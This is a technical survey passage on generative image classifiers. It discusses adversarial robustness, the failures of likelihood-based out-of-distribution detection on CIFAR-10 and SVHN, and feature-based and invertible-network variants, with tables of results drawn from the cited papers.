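Suppose a flow labels a photograph of a ship as a frog. A threshold on the class score can catch this only if the ship's score under "frog" is low compared with the scores of genuine frogs. But a model can be almost certain that a picture shows a ship and still give it a normal score as a frog. With ten equally common classes, the right class has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if its log-likelihood exceeds each of the others by

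$$\ln 9 + \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

For an error of 1 in 100,000, this is 2.2 + 11.5, or about 14 natural units, which is the 20-bit lead from the discussion of accuracy. At 3.53 bits per dimension, the log-likelihood of a whole CIFAR-10 image is about −7,500 in the same units.

The log-likelihoods of genuine photographs differ from one another by far more than 14. Fetaya and colleagues accepted an image if encoding it took at most 4 bits per dimension, which puts the threshold about 1,000 below the average log-likelihood, and 21.4% of the genuine test images still failed. A penalty of 14 is too small to detect against this variation. The leads can be larger than 14, but the team found that the difference between a test image's scores under the right class and the best wrong class was much smaller than the variation between images.

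For a wrong label to stand out, it would have to lower the log-likelihood by about 1,000 nats. That would imply an error probability of about $e^{-1000}$, but the model mislabels one test image in six.

A lead of 14 would not be enough on MNIST either, where the threshold was 200 to 300 below the average. If rejection works better on digits, it must be because images between two classes score low under every class.

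### Blending two images

Fetaya and colleagues tested this by taking two images $x_0$ and $x_1$ from different classes and computing

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x_1$$

for 100 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They used only originals that the model accepted and labelled correctly. A half-and-half blend of a 3 and a 7 is two grey digits on top of each other, and a good model of digits should reject it.

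On MNIST, the likelihood of a blend of two images fell as the blend moved away from either original, and all the blends stayed above the acceptance threshold in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, all the blends stayed above the threshold in 100% of 1,179 pairs, even though the threshold rejected more than a fifth of real photographs. The CIFAR-10 blends had, on average, a slightly higher likelihood than the real photographs, and their predicted label changed gradually from one class to the other.

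One reason may be that blending reduces contrast. The average of two unrelated images has about half their variance, and many density models assign higher likelihood to low-contrast photographs. Blending MNIST digits produces large grey strokes, which real digits almost never have.

A model can also assign high likelihood to the space between two groups of data because it fits them too coarsely. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this with a single Gaussian fitted to data whose centre is atypical. If the data form two narrow clusters on either side of zero, the best fit is centred on zero, so its density peaks where there are no data. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for missing a cluster but only mildly for putting some density in the gap.

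### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Fetaya and colleagues attacked the flows with two methods, and the blending results help explain the outcome. The first was a gradient attack that searches for a small $L_2$ change. The second was the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image with the wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. To fool the detector as well, they added a penalty for low likelihood to the gradient attack. For the Boundary Attack, they treated "non-image" as an eleventh class and started from a real image of the target class, because the detector rejects random starting points.

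The table gives the share of attacks that changed the label without being detected, within an $L_2$ distance of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10. The ranges span the results for the two flows.

| Attack | Aimed at | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Classifier | 0–1% | 0% |
| Gradient | Classifier and detector | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary | Classifier | 36–43% | 67–72% |
| Boundary | Classifier and detector | 0% | 100% |

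The modified Boundary Attack must move from one real image to another without entering a region that the detector rejects. On CIFAR-10 it always found such a path, and the final changes were tiny. A distance of 0.13, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

The 0% on MNIST makes the digit model look safer than it is. The ordinary Boundary Attack, which ignored the detector, still evaded it on 36% to 43% of the digits, so the modified attack failed to find undetected adversarial examples that existed. On CIFAR-10, only the comparison with the Boundary Attack shows how much the gradient attack missed. Anyone who had run the gradient attack alone would have concluded that the likelihood detector works on photographs.

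### Digits on photographic backgrounds

CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in many ways, including colour and how hard the images are to classify. To find the cause of the failure, Fetaya and colleagues ran the blending test on their MNIST digits with photographic backgrounds. They also trained flows on versions with blurred backgrounds, which are easier to describe.

| Images | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
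|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Strongly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
| Slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Sharp backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

On digits with sharp backgrounds, the classifier was almost as accurate as on plain digits, but blending two images no longer lowered the likelihood. A classifier can therefore be accurate even when its likelihood is not useful for rejecting bad inputs, and this failure can occur without colour or difficult classes.

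Fetaya and colleagues attribute the failure to the large amount of variation that remains once the class is known. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of contrast, because blending two of these images also blends their backgrounds, which lowers background contrast. Blending two different digits placed on the same background would change only the digit. If the model still accepted those blends, lower background contrast could not be the reason. Blending results for the blurred backgrounds would also show whether the failure grows with the amount of irrelevant detail.

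### A nearly perfect model that is easy to fool

A better density model would not necessarily solve the problem. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case in which the model is almost exactly right, but an attacker can still fool it on nearly half of all inputs without being detected.

The construction relies on the fact that a ball's volume grows as its radius to the power $d$, the number of dimensions. A ball of radius 1 therefore fills 83% of a ball of radius 1.1 in two dimensions, 15% in 20 dimensions, and about one part in 190 million in 200 dimensions. In high dimensions, almost all of the larger ball's volume is in its thin outer shell.

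Take 200 dimensions and two equally common classes, A and B. The table shows how each class divides its probability between three regions, with it spread evenly within each region. (The numbers are chosen for illustration and satisfy the conditions of the published proof.)

| Distance from the centre | A, truth | A, model | B, truth and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.0000005% | 0.001% |
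| 1 to 1.1 | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 0% |
| 2 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 99.999% |

The model is exactly right about B. For A, it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1, so it puts too little in the inner ball. Even so, its average log-likelihood is only about 0.006 below that of the true distribution, and it labels 99.95% of ordinary inputs correctly.

In the inner ball, however, the model is badly wrong. A is 100 times as common there as B, so the correct label is A with 99% probability. The model's densities make B 1,900 times as common as A, so it classifies the input as B with 99.95% confidence.

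An attacker can move almost any input from class A towards the centre by about 0.1, which is small compared with the distance of about 1.5 between two random inputs from that class. The right label is still A, but the model now classifies the input as B. A likelihood threshold can't detect the change because $p(x)$ has risen by a factor of 1,900.

The model is wrong in a region that contains only 0.05% of the data, but half of the data lie within 0.1 of that region. Likelihood training penalises errors according to how often data fall in the regions where they occur, whereas an attacker only needs such a region to be close to an input.

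For the general proof, let $\Delta$ be the size of the attack, $\epsilon$ the allowed Kullback–Leibler divergence between model and truth (in either direction), and $\delta$ the allowed doubt about each label. The share $\lambda$ of class A in the inner ball has to satisfy

$$\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)^2 \frac{1}{(1+\Delta)^d} < \lambda < \frac{\epsilon}{d\,\ln(1+\Delta)}.$$

As $d$ grows, the lower limit shrinks exponentially while the upper limit shrinks only in proportion to $1/d$, so a suitable $\lambda$ always exists once $d is large enough. For any target error, however small, there are therefore a dataset and a model that meet the target but are still easy to attack.

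This rules out a general guarantee that a generative classifier close to the true distribution will resist or detect attacks. It doesn't show that photographs or digits have this geometry, and a particular model may still be robust on particular data. Javanmard and Mehrabi's result that the exact distribution can give a robust classifier under certain conditions is consistent with this, because here the exact distribution would label the attacked inputs correctly. Guarantees for individual images, such as the ABS bound, are also unaffected, because they depend on the trained model and not on how close it is to the true distribution.

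### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

Likelihood can fail to reject ordinary images from another source, as well as artificial inputs such as blends and attacks. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on one dataset and measured the likelihood it assigned to images from another. FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

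| Trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

Lower bits per dimension mean higher likelihood, so the model trained on animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to house numbers (SVHN) than to new photographs of animals and vehicles, by about 3,300 bits per image. VAEs and PixelCNN, the predecessor of PixelCNN++, showed the same pattern. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, and averaging five flows didn't change the result. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

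The failure goes in only one direction, since a flow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. This may partly explain why likelihood looked so promising in the digit experiments, because MNIST is simple and most foreign images are more complicated than a digit.

### Explanations of the failure

The likelihood that a model gives to a foreign dataset depends on how variable the dataset is as well as on how well the model fits it. If $q$ is the distribution of the foreign images and $p_\theta$ the model,

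$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = H(q) + D_{KL}[q\,\|\,p_\theta],$$

where the entropy $H(q)$ is the number of bits that a perfect model of the foreign images would need. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, base their explanation on this entropy.

In the figures from Nalisnick and colleagues, a flow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension to encode SVHN's house numbers, so a perfect model would need no more than that. The CIFAR-10 flow needs 2.389 for the same images, so its poor fit adds at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. This excess is strong evidence that the images don't come from CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show in the likelihood because house numbers are so much easier to describe than the objects in CIFAR-10.

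Despite its poor fit, a model never trained on house numbers needs surprisingly few extra bits to describe one, only 16% more than a model trained on them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows mostly learn local correlations between pixels, which are similar in all kinds of photographs. This would explain the small difference, and it fits the finding that labels have little effect on likelihood.

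Nalisnick and colleagues had a simpler explanation based on variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. A bell-shaped density is highest at its centre, so images closer to the centre get higher likelihoods. They derived this for flows that stretch space equally around every image, and confirmed that reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood.

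Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, give good evidence that variance isn't the full explanation. When they added faint noise to SVHN, it became less likely than CIFAR-10 under Glow, even though its pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. (They give the noise variance as 0.0064, but that must be the standard deviation, because a variance that large would have raised the pixel variance much more.) The test used an ordinary Glow model, so it doesn't contradict the derivation for the restricted flows.

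Lu and colleagues argue that deep networks in general rank simple images above complex ones. Five of the six models they tested ranked CIFAR-10 images in a similar order, with smooth, uncluttered images at the top. Even when they trained Glow on a single, very complex photograph, its ranking of the test images had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with that of the fully trained model. For PixelCNN++, the correlation was only 0.13, so this tendency depends partly on the architecture, but they leave its cause open.

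### High density without much probability

A model can assign a high likelihood to images of house numbers and still never generate one. The likelihood of an image is a density, so a region where it is high can still have little probability if the region is small enough.

A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ away from it, where the log-density is about 1,500 lower. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed rejecting inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood.

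*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) adds that simple images vary in fewer directions. In its example, a model in three dimensions puts most of its probability on a thin sheet and a little on a distant needle. If the sheet is 1 long, 1 wide and 0.0001 thick, and the needle is 1 long and 0.0001 thick with a thousandth of the probability, the density at the centre of the needle is ten times that at the centre of the sheet, yet only one in a thousand of the model's samples comes from the needle.

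Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute the typicality explanation and argue that the models misestimate the distribution. Kamkari and colleagues object that a flow can give out-of-distribution images higher likelihoods than its own samples, which follow its distribution by definition. Likewise, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concludes that a failed likelihood test does not necessarily mean that the model is miscalibrated.

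Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bad model. If real photographs of animals and vehicles never look like house numbers, a model of those photographs is wrong to assign house numbers a high density. But if the region containing house numbers has almost no probability, this error hardly affects the training objective or the generated samples. The same kind of error can occur in the inner ball of the counterexample, and improving the average likelihood may not remove it.

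### Corrections

Most proposed corrections combine the likelihood with a second measurement. A likelihood ratio compares the model with a second model of images in general, which would reveal the hidden 1,000 bits in the SVHN example. Complexity correction replaces the second model with an image compressor and treats an image as suspicious if the model needs many more bits than expected from the size of its compressed file. WAIC, an ensemble method, penalises images on which separately trained models disagree.

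*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) compares several corrections and proposes another, SITN. For a typical image, the entries of a flow's latent code should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. SITN checks whether the entries have the right distribution and whether they are correlated. A code that alternates between 1 and −1 is obviously not random noise, but it has exactly the typical length, so its density under the normal distribution looks ordinary.

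The table gives the probability that the score rates a random foreign image as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the score usually rates the genuine image as more suspicious. CelebA contains photographs of faces.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | WAIC | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
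| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

Complexity correction fixes the failure on SVHN but does worse than plain likelihood on four of the other five pairs. Kamkari and colleagues also found that complexity correction and a likelihood-ratio method both lost accuracy on pairs where plain likelihood already worked. Researchers seem to have designed these corrections around a few well-known failures. Kamkari and colleagues' own correction didn't have this problem. It accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its estimated number of directions of variation are high, and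 it scored 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.655 against CelebA.

SITN is the best method in five of the six rows, but its score of 0.671 for telling faces from CIFAR-10 objects is still poor. It also flags some genuine photographs with large uniform backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn these areas into proper noise. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SITN averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for likelihood. Likelihood scored 0.20 on blurred images and 0.19 on those with altered contrast, because these images usually had higher likelihoods than the clean ones.

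None of these comparisons includes an attacker who tries to evade the correction. A better detector of foreign images also wouldn't necessarily catch wrong labels. Blended photographs had only slightly higher likelihoods than real ones, so a typicality test would probably accept them too.

Some recent results suggest that better density models won't be enough. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a generative model of image features got steadily better at detecting foreign images as it was made worse. In the paper's one-dimensional example, genuine data lie around 0 and foreign data around 2. The correct model, centred on 0, ranks a foreign point as less likely than a genuine one 86% of the time. A badly wrong model centred far to the left does so 92% of the time, because it gives genuine values on the far left a high likelihood. *OOD Detection with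 immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows mostly do better than fully trained ones. But Nalisnick and colleagues found SVHN more likely throughout training, so stopping early isn't dependable on its own.

The wrong model does better in this example only because the foreign data happen to lie to the right. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance results without assumptions about which foreign inputs matter. Zhang and Wischik defend likelihood ratios as a principled method for this task in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. A ratio at least makes the assumption explicit, because one has to choose the second model.

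Other methods use information from outside the density model. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) distorts each image before scoring it, with stronger distortion for images that are less similar to a stored set of training images. This corrected the likelihoods even when the flow received noise instead of the image, which suggests that the improvement comes mostly from the comparison with the stored images.

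In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) applied a diffusion model to features from a pretrained network instead of to pixels, and likelihood then matched the leading detection methods. They conclude that properties of the pixel space cause the failure and that likelihood itself isn't flawed. However, as with Wang's SDIM-logit, an attacker who fools the feature network may also get past the detector.

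## Adapting the method to natural images

Classifiers can also use the features of a trained network instead of pixels, as Li and colleagues did in 2019 so that deep Bayes could handle all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Others have tried to stop decoders from reproducing images of the wrong class, or have replaced the VAE with an invertible network that needs no search. These changes recover much of the lost accuracy, but it is less clear how much of the robustness they preserve.

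### Comparing features instead of pixels

Squared pixel error is a poor measure of similarity for textures such as fur. For example, a patch of 10 × 10 pixels might have black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. If a decoder draws the same stripes one pixel too far to the right, every pixel is wrong by 1 and the squared error is 100. If it draws plain grey, every pixel is wrong by 0.5 and the squared error is 25. A decoder that can't predict the exact position of each hair therefore does best to draw a blur.

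The middle layers of an image classifier respond to patterns such as "stripes in this area", and their outputs change much less when the stripes move by a pixel. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of outputs of one such layer, the distance between two images becomes

$$\lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2.$$

Researchers call this a perceptual loss. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which decisions based on it agreed well with people's judgements of which images look alike.

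For natural images, deep Bayes takes as input the features from VGG16, a convolutional network that someone else had already trained on CIFAR-10. The decoder now predicts the features that an image of a given class should have, instead of producing a picture. The class score depends on how close the actual features are to this prediction.

They tried features from two places in the network: the ninth convolutional layer, and the first dense layer, which comes after all 13 convolutional layers. As a control they used DBX, a discriminative classifier that compresses the same features into a random code and predicts the label from it, without a decoder. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and under PGD at three $L_\infty$ distances. (A change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps.)

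| Classifier | Features | Clean | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 alone | – | 93.6% | 18.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| DBX | Convolutional | 93.2% | 24.0% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GBY | Convolutional | 88.3% | 66.5% | 26.6% | 3.2% |
| GBZ | Convolutional | 91.8% | 61.1% | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| DBX | Dense | 93.5% | 23.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GBY | Dense | 93.2% | 31.2% | 8.5% | 2.6% |
| GBZ | Dense | 92.6% | 37.7% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

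Clean accuracy rose to around 90%, whereas the two pixel-based versions that Li and colleagues tried on all ten classes were below 50%. The improvement came from VGG16, since none of the combinations was more accurate than VGG16 alone.

The comparison with DBX is the best evidence that the generative part helps. With the same convolutional features and an attack at 0.02, GBZ classified 38.3% of the images correctly, while DBX classified 3.0% correctly.

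The figures are still low. In the earlier test on aeroplanes and frogs, the pixel-based GBZ kept an accuracy of 83.9% at a distance of 0.05, compared with 24.2% here. The two figures are not directly comparable, because telling two classes apart is much easier than telling ten apart, and guessing between two gets half of the answers right. But they are not evidence that deep Bayes is more robust with features than with pixels. Testing this would require running both versions on the same two classes.

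The attacks also missed some adversarial examples. Li and colleagues ran the momentum attack on the same classifiers, and at a limit of 0.01 it cut the accuracy of GBY with convolutional features to 39.1%, compared with 66.5% under PGD. Against GBZ, quadrupling the limit from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered accuracy under the momentum attack only from 29.1% to 22.6%, while PGD brought it down to 2.3%. The momentum attack probably got stuck, since the larger limit should have helped it more. Both attacks changed each pixel in steps of 0.01, which is as large as the smallest limit in the table and too coarse for fine adjustments.

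### Detection with features

Rejecting inputs by their likelihood worked much better with convolutional features than with pixels. Logit detection caught 20% of the successful PGD attacks on the feature-based GBZ at 0.01, 60% at 0.02 and 97% at 0.05. On the pixel-based GBZ, it caught only 17% at 0.05.

Multiplying the share of wrong labels by the share that went undetected gives the share of all images that were mislabelled without detection, which is about 31% at 0.01, 24% at 0.02 and 2% at 0.05. But an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.05 can also change it by only 0.01, so at least 31% of images are at risk at 0.05. The measured figure is only 2% because the attack was not designed to evade the detector and changed the pixels more than necessary.

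KL detection, which compares the ten probabilities with their usual pattern, caught 90% of GBZ's errors even at a distance of 0.01. It caught 94% for VGG16 alone at that distance, so this success has little to do with generative classification. GBZ had a clear advantage only at larger distances, such as 0.05, where KL detection caught 98% of its errors but only 67% of VGG16's.

Li and colleagues used only the pixel-based classifiers when they tested attacks designed to evade the detector and when they checked for gradient masking.

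### Whether borrowed features bring the weakness back

The appeal of ABS was that a small change to the image can only change the squared error by a small amount. This no longer holds if a neural network comes before the comparison. Suppose the network can stretch a change to the image by up to a factor of $S$ on its way to the features. In the guarantee for ABS with equal latent penalties, $a$ was the distance to the image's own reconstruction and $d$ the distance to the nearest picture of another class. If one measures both between features, the guarantee for changes to the image becomes

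$$\varepsilon < \frac{d-a}{2S}.$$

With $a = 2$ and $d = 4$, any change to the features shorter than 1 is harmless. But if $S$ is 50, this protects the image only against changes shorter than 0.02. Discriminative training favors networks that stretch the patterns separating classes in the training data. Tiny changes easily fool VGG16, which suggests that it stretches some of these patterns a lot.

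The stretching can also build up from layer to layer. If each layer stretches a change by up to 1.5 times, nine layers can stretch it by up to 38 times and 14 layers by up to 292 times. This would explain why the convolutional features gave much better results than the dense ones for GBZ. The choice of layer made almost no difference for the discriminative DBX. Li and colleagues suggest this is because DBX learned its own high-level features from the convolutional ones.

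They also warn that the combination is unlikely to resist every attack. Perceptual distance doesn't perfectly match human vision, so an attacker with full access might find an image that looks almost unchanged to a person but has features close to those of the wrong class.

The adapted attack by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues supported this. It reduced this version of GBZ to below 5% accuracy at a distance of about 0.03, where the original PGD results would suggest between 24% and 38%. Because the label network decides the outcome in GBZ, the version on VGG16 features has a discriminative network at each end and a generative model in between that contributes little to the choice of label.

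### A hybrid that models the image and its features

Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, put a different VAE classifier on top of a pretrained VGG network. Its decoder must reconstruct both the original image $x_1$ and the features $x_2$. The decoder also receives the candidate label $y$, which avoids the particular flaw in GBZ because a wrong label can directly worsen the reconstruction.

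The model has two latent codes. One, $z$, covers ordinary variation, and the other, $m$, stands for whatever an attacker has done to the image. This idea comes from Deep CAMA, an earlier classifier that treats an attack as one of the causes of the image, alongside its class. Deep CAMA used no pretrained features, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 50%. The class score for the hybrid is

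$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(z_k)\,p(y)\,p(x_1, x_2|y, z_k, m)}{q(z_k|x_1, x_2, y, m)}.$$

Zhao and colleagues trained the model only on clean images, with $m$ set to zero. At test time, another network estimates $m$ from the image, the features and the label.

It is hard to see how this last network could work. The published training objective doesn't include it, so nothing in the formulas would train it to recognise an attack. The decoder has also only been trained with $m = 0$, so it can't have learned how to use other values. Unless the code does more than the formulas describe, $m$ is close to random noise, which can make gradients less useful to an attacker without removing any adversarial examples.

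The reported robustness is high. With features from the ninth convolutional layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.5% without an attack, over 80% under PGD at a distance of 0.05 and about 50% at 0.1. A single-step gradient attack lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at any distance up to 0.2. In tests by Li and colleagues, the same kind of attack at 0.2 halved the accuracy of GBZ.

There are several reasons to doubt these figures:

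- Zhao and colleagues write that they used PGD with the $L_2$ distance. An $L_2$ change of 0.1, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is less than half a brightness step per value, and surviving it would mean little. However, their undefended VGG16 fell below 20% before the limit reached 0.05, much as it did in the $L_\infty$ tests by Li and colleagues, so the limit may have applied to each pixel after all.
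- Repeating the single-step attack up to 30 times never brought the hybrid's accuracy down to 40%. Such a repeated attack is almost the same as PGD under an $L_\infty$ limit, yet PGD did much more damage. This could be due to different distances, but it is also typical of gradients that mislead the attacker.
- A per-pixel change of 0.2 is plainly visible, and random noise of that size would probably be enough to confuse an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It would be surprising if a classifier built on such a network lost so little accuracy to a real attack.

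Zhao and colleagues don't describe an attack that averages over the random codes, and they leave black-box attacks to future work. They present the hybrid as a less computationally demanding alternative to adversarial training, but they don't compare it with an adversarially trained discriminative network.

They attribute the robustness to the model being easier to interpret, but two of their three measures of interpretability are the size of the change and the number of attack steps needed to fool the model. Both measure robustness itself, so they are bound to correlate with it. For the third measure, they remove the 30% of pixels that seem most important to a model's decision, retrain the model and record how much accuracy it loses. The hybrid with shallower features scored highest on this, at 0.74. But GBZ, the most robust of the earlier models they compared it with, scored 0.43, below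 the undefended VGG16's 0.48.

Clean accuracy depends on the layer that supplies the features, and this result is more useful. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Zhao and colleagues used the slightly larger VGG19.

| Dataset | Features from an earlier layer | Features from a later layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.3% | 69.4% |

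Zhao and colleagues found, as Li and colleagues had, that using features from later layers makes the classifier easier to attack. Using the earlier layer instead lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point on the two CIFAR datasets, but lowers it by 22 points on Tiny-ImageNet. If this pattern continues, classifying realistic photographs accurately will require the least robust features. Zhao and colleagues report no attacks on the Tiny-ImageNet models, so it is unknown how robust the classifier is at 69.4% accuracy.

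### Decoders that reproduce the wrong class

Better features don't help if the frog model's decoder can also reproduce images of trucks. Ju's Berkeley thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, calls such outputs out-of-domain reconstructions and treats them as a central obstacle for generative classifiers on complex images.

The problem gets worse as the decoder becomes more powerful. Photographs need longer codes than digits, and each additional entry lets the decoder produce more images, including some of other classes. Suppose the truck decoder reconstructs a photograph of a truck with an error of 28 and the frog decoder with an error of 30. The label is correct, but the margin is only 2, and a small change to the image could reverse it. If restricting both decoders raises the errors to 35 and 60, both reconstruct the truck less accurately, but the margin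 grows to 25.

One direct remedy is to train each decoder to reproduce some images of the other classes badly. This explicitly trains the models to separate the classes, which likelihood training alone does not do, much as the label term did for flows. However, adding a class may then require retraining all the other models, which removes an advantage of keeping them separate. A decoder trained to reproduce ordinary trucks badly may also still reproduce unusual trucks well, and an attacker would search for such images.

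Ju and David Wagner built on ABS in 2020 with a model called E-ABS. According to the thesis, a method to counter out-of-domain reconstructions, combined with other changes, extended robust generative classification from simple digits to structured colour images. This is an advance on MNIST, though the class determines more of the picture in images with a regular structure than in photographs of animals.

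Ju presents a separate method to address the same fault on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and finds that the measure of similarity is also critical. A new metric significantly improved generative classifiers on these images. This agrees with the results on VGG features and suggests that fixing only the decoder or only the distance would not be enough.

The last part of the thesis starts from discriminative networks and uses randomised smoothing, a technique that classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and counts the labels. The noise limits what an attacker can do, whatever the network looks like inside. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per pixel value, an $L_2$ change of $\varepsilon$ can shift the share of noisy copies that receive a given label by at most

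$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 8 percentage points. A label that 70% of the copies receive would therefore keep its majority. Ju's method uses discriminative networks in this way to model the distribution of images under noise, and in experiments it made unprotected networks more robust. It is a promising way around the weakness of borrowed features, because the limit holds even if the network itself stretches small changes enormously.

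### Training the generative model on attacks

*Generative Robust Classification* (2022) uses adversarial training to learn the generative classifier's density model for each class, whereas Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did not train their feature networks on adversarial examples. The resulting classifier was competitive with an adversarially trained discriminative one on clean images and under attacks of limited size. It did much better than the discriminative one when attacks were larger than those used in training.

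That last result matters because real attackers can exceed the limit chosen for training, and the accuracy of Madry's MNIST network fell steeply just beyond it. A generative classifier whose accuracy fell more slowly would be safer in practice. But a weak attack is also more likely to miss adversarial examples when larger perturbations are allowed, so the comparison deserves the same scrutiny that deep Bayes received.

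The generative version also produced images closer to the training data, both when it generated samples and when it altered an image to fit another class. This suggests that it learned more about what each class looks like. It also benefited from stronger data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, without averaging the network's weights over the course of training. The usual discriminative form of adversarial training needs this averaging to benefit from stronger augmentation.

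ABS never trained on adversarial attacks, so its robustness could not be specific to attacks seen in training. A generative classifier with adversarial training gets better results on harder images, but its robustness may be specific to the attacks it trained on.

### Avoiding a search for every class

The latent search in ABS is far too slow for 1,000 classes. A single generator that takes the label as an input, like the decoder in some versions of deep Bayes, could replace the 1,000 decoders and save memory, but scoring an image under every class would still require inverting the generator once per label. One could instead treat the label as continuous and search for it together with the code. The best match might then lie between two classes, however, and a gradient-based search could end at a wrong class because it started near it.

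Render-and-compare systems have a shorter search because they search only over the pose of a 3D model, and they already compare features instead of pixels. But if each class has its own feature extractor, errors aren't directly comparable across classes, since one extractor may produce larger numbers than another. Sharing one extractor puts the errors on the same scale, but an attack on that extractor then affects every class score at once.

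An invertible network computes the image's code $z$ in one pass, without a search. The classifier then compares this code with the centre of each class, so a thousand classes add only a thousand distances to the computation. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak et al., 2021) applied this approach to ImageNet, whereas earlier work on generative classifiers had mostly used simple datasets such as MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR.

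The price becomes clear from the formula for the class scores. Suppose each class has a Gaussian of the same width around its own centre $\mu_y$. The determinant in the flow's likelihood is the same for every class and drops out of the comparison:

$$\log p(x|y) - \log p(x|c) = (\mu_y - \mu_c)\cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_y\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2\right).$$

This is a weighted sum of the entries of $z$ plus a constant, which is what the last layer of a discriminative network computes. If two centres are 6 apart and an image's code lies on its own centre, an attacker has to move the code a little more than 3 towards the other centre. If the network stretches changes in that direction by a factor of 30, a change of just over 0.1 to the image is enough. Invertibility doesn't prevent this. A network that stretches one direction by a factor of 30 and shrinks another by the same factor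 has a determinant of 1, so the stretching may not show in the likelihood.

The label also has even less influence on likelihood training than it does on CIFAR-10. Knowing which of 1,000 labels is correct provides about 10 bits of information, while the model must describe about 150,000 values in a 224 × 224 pixel photograph.

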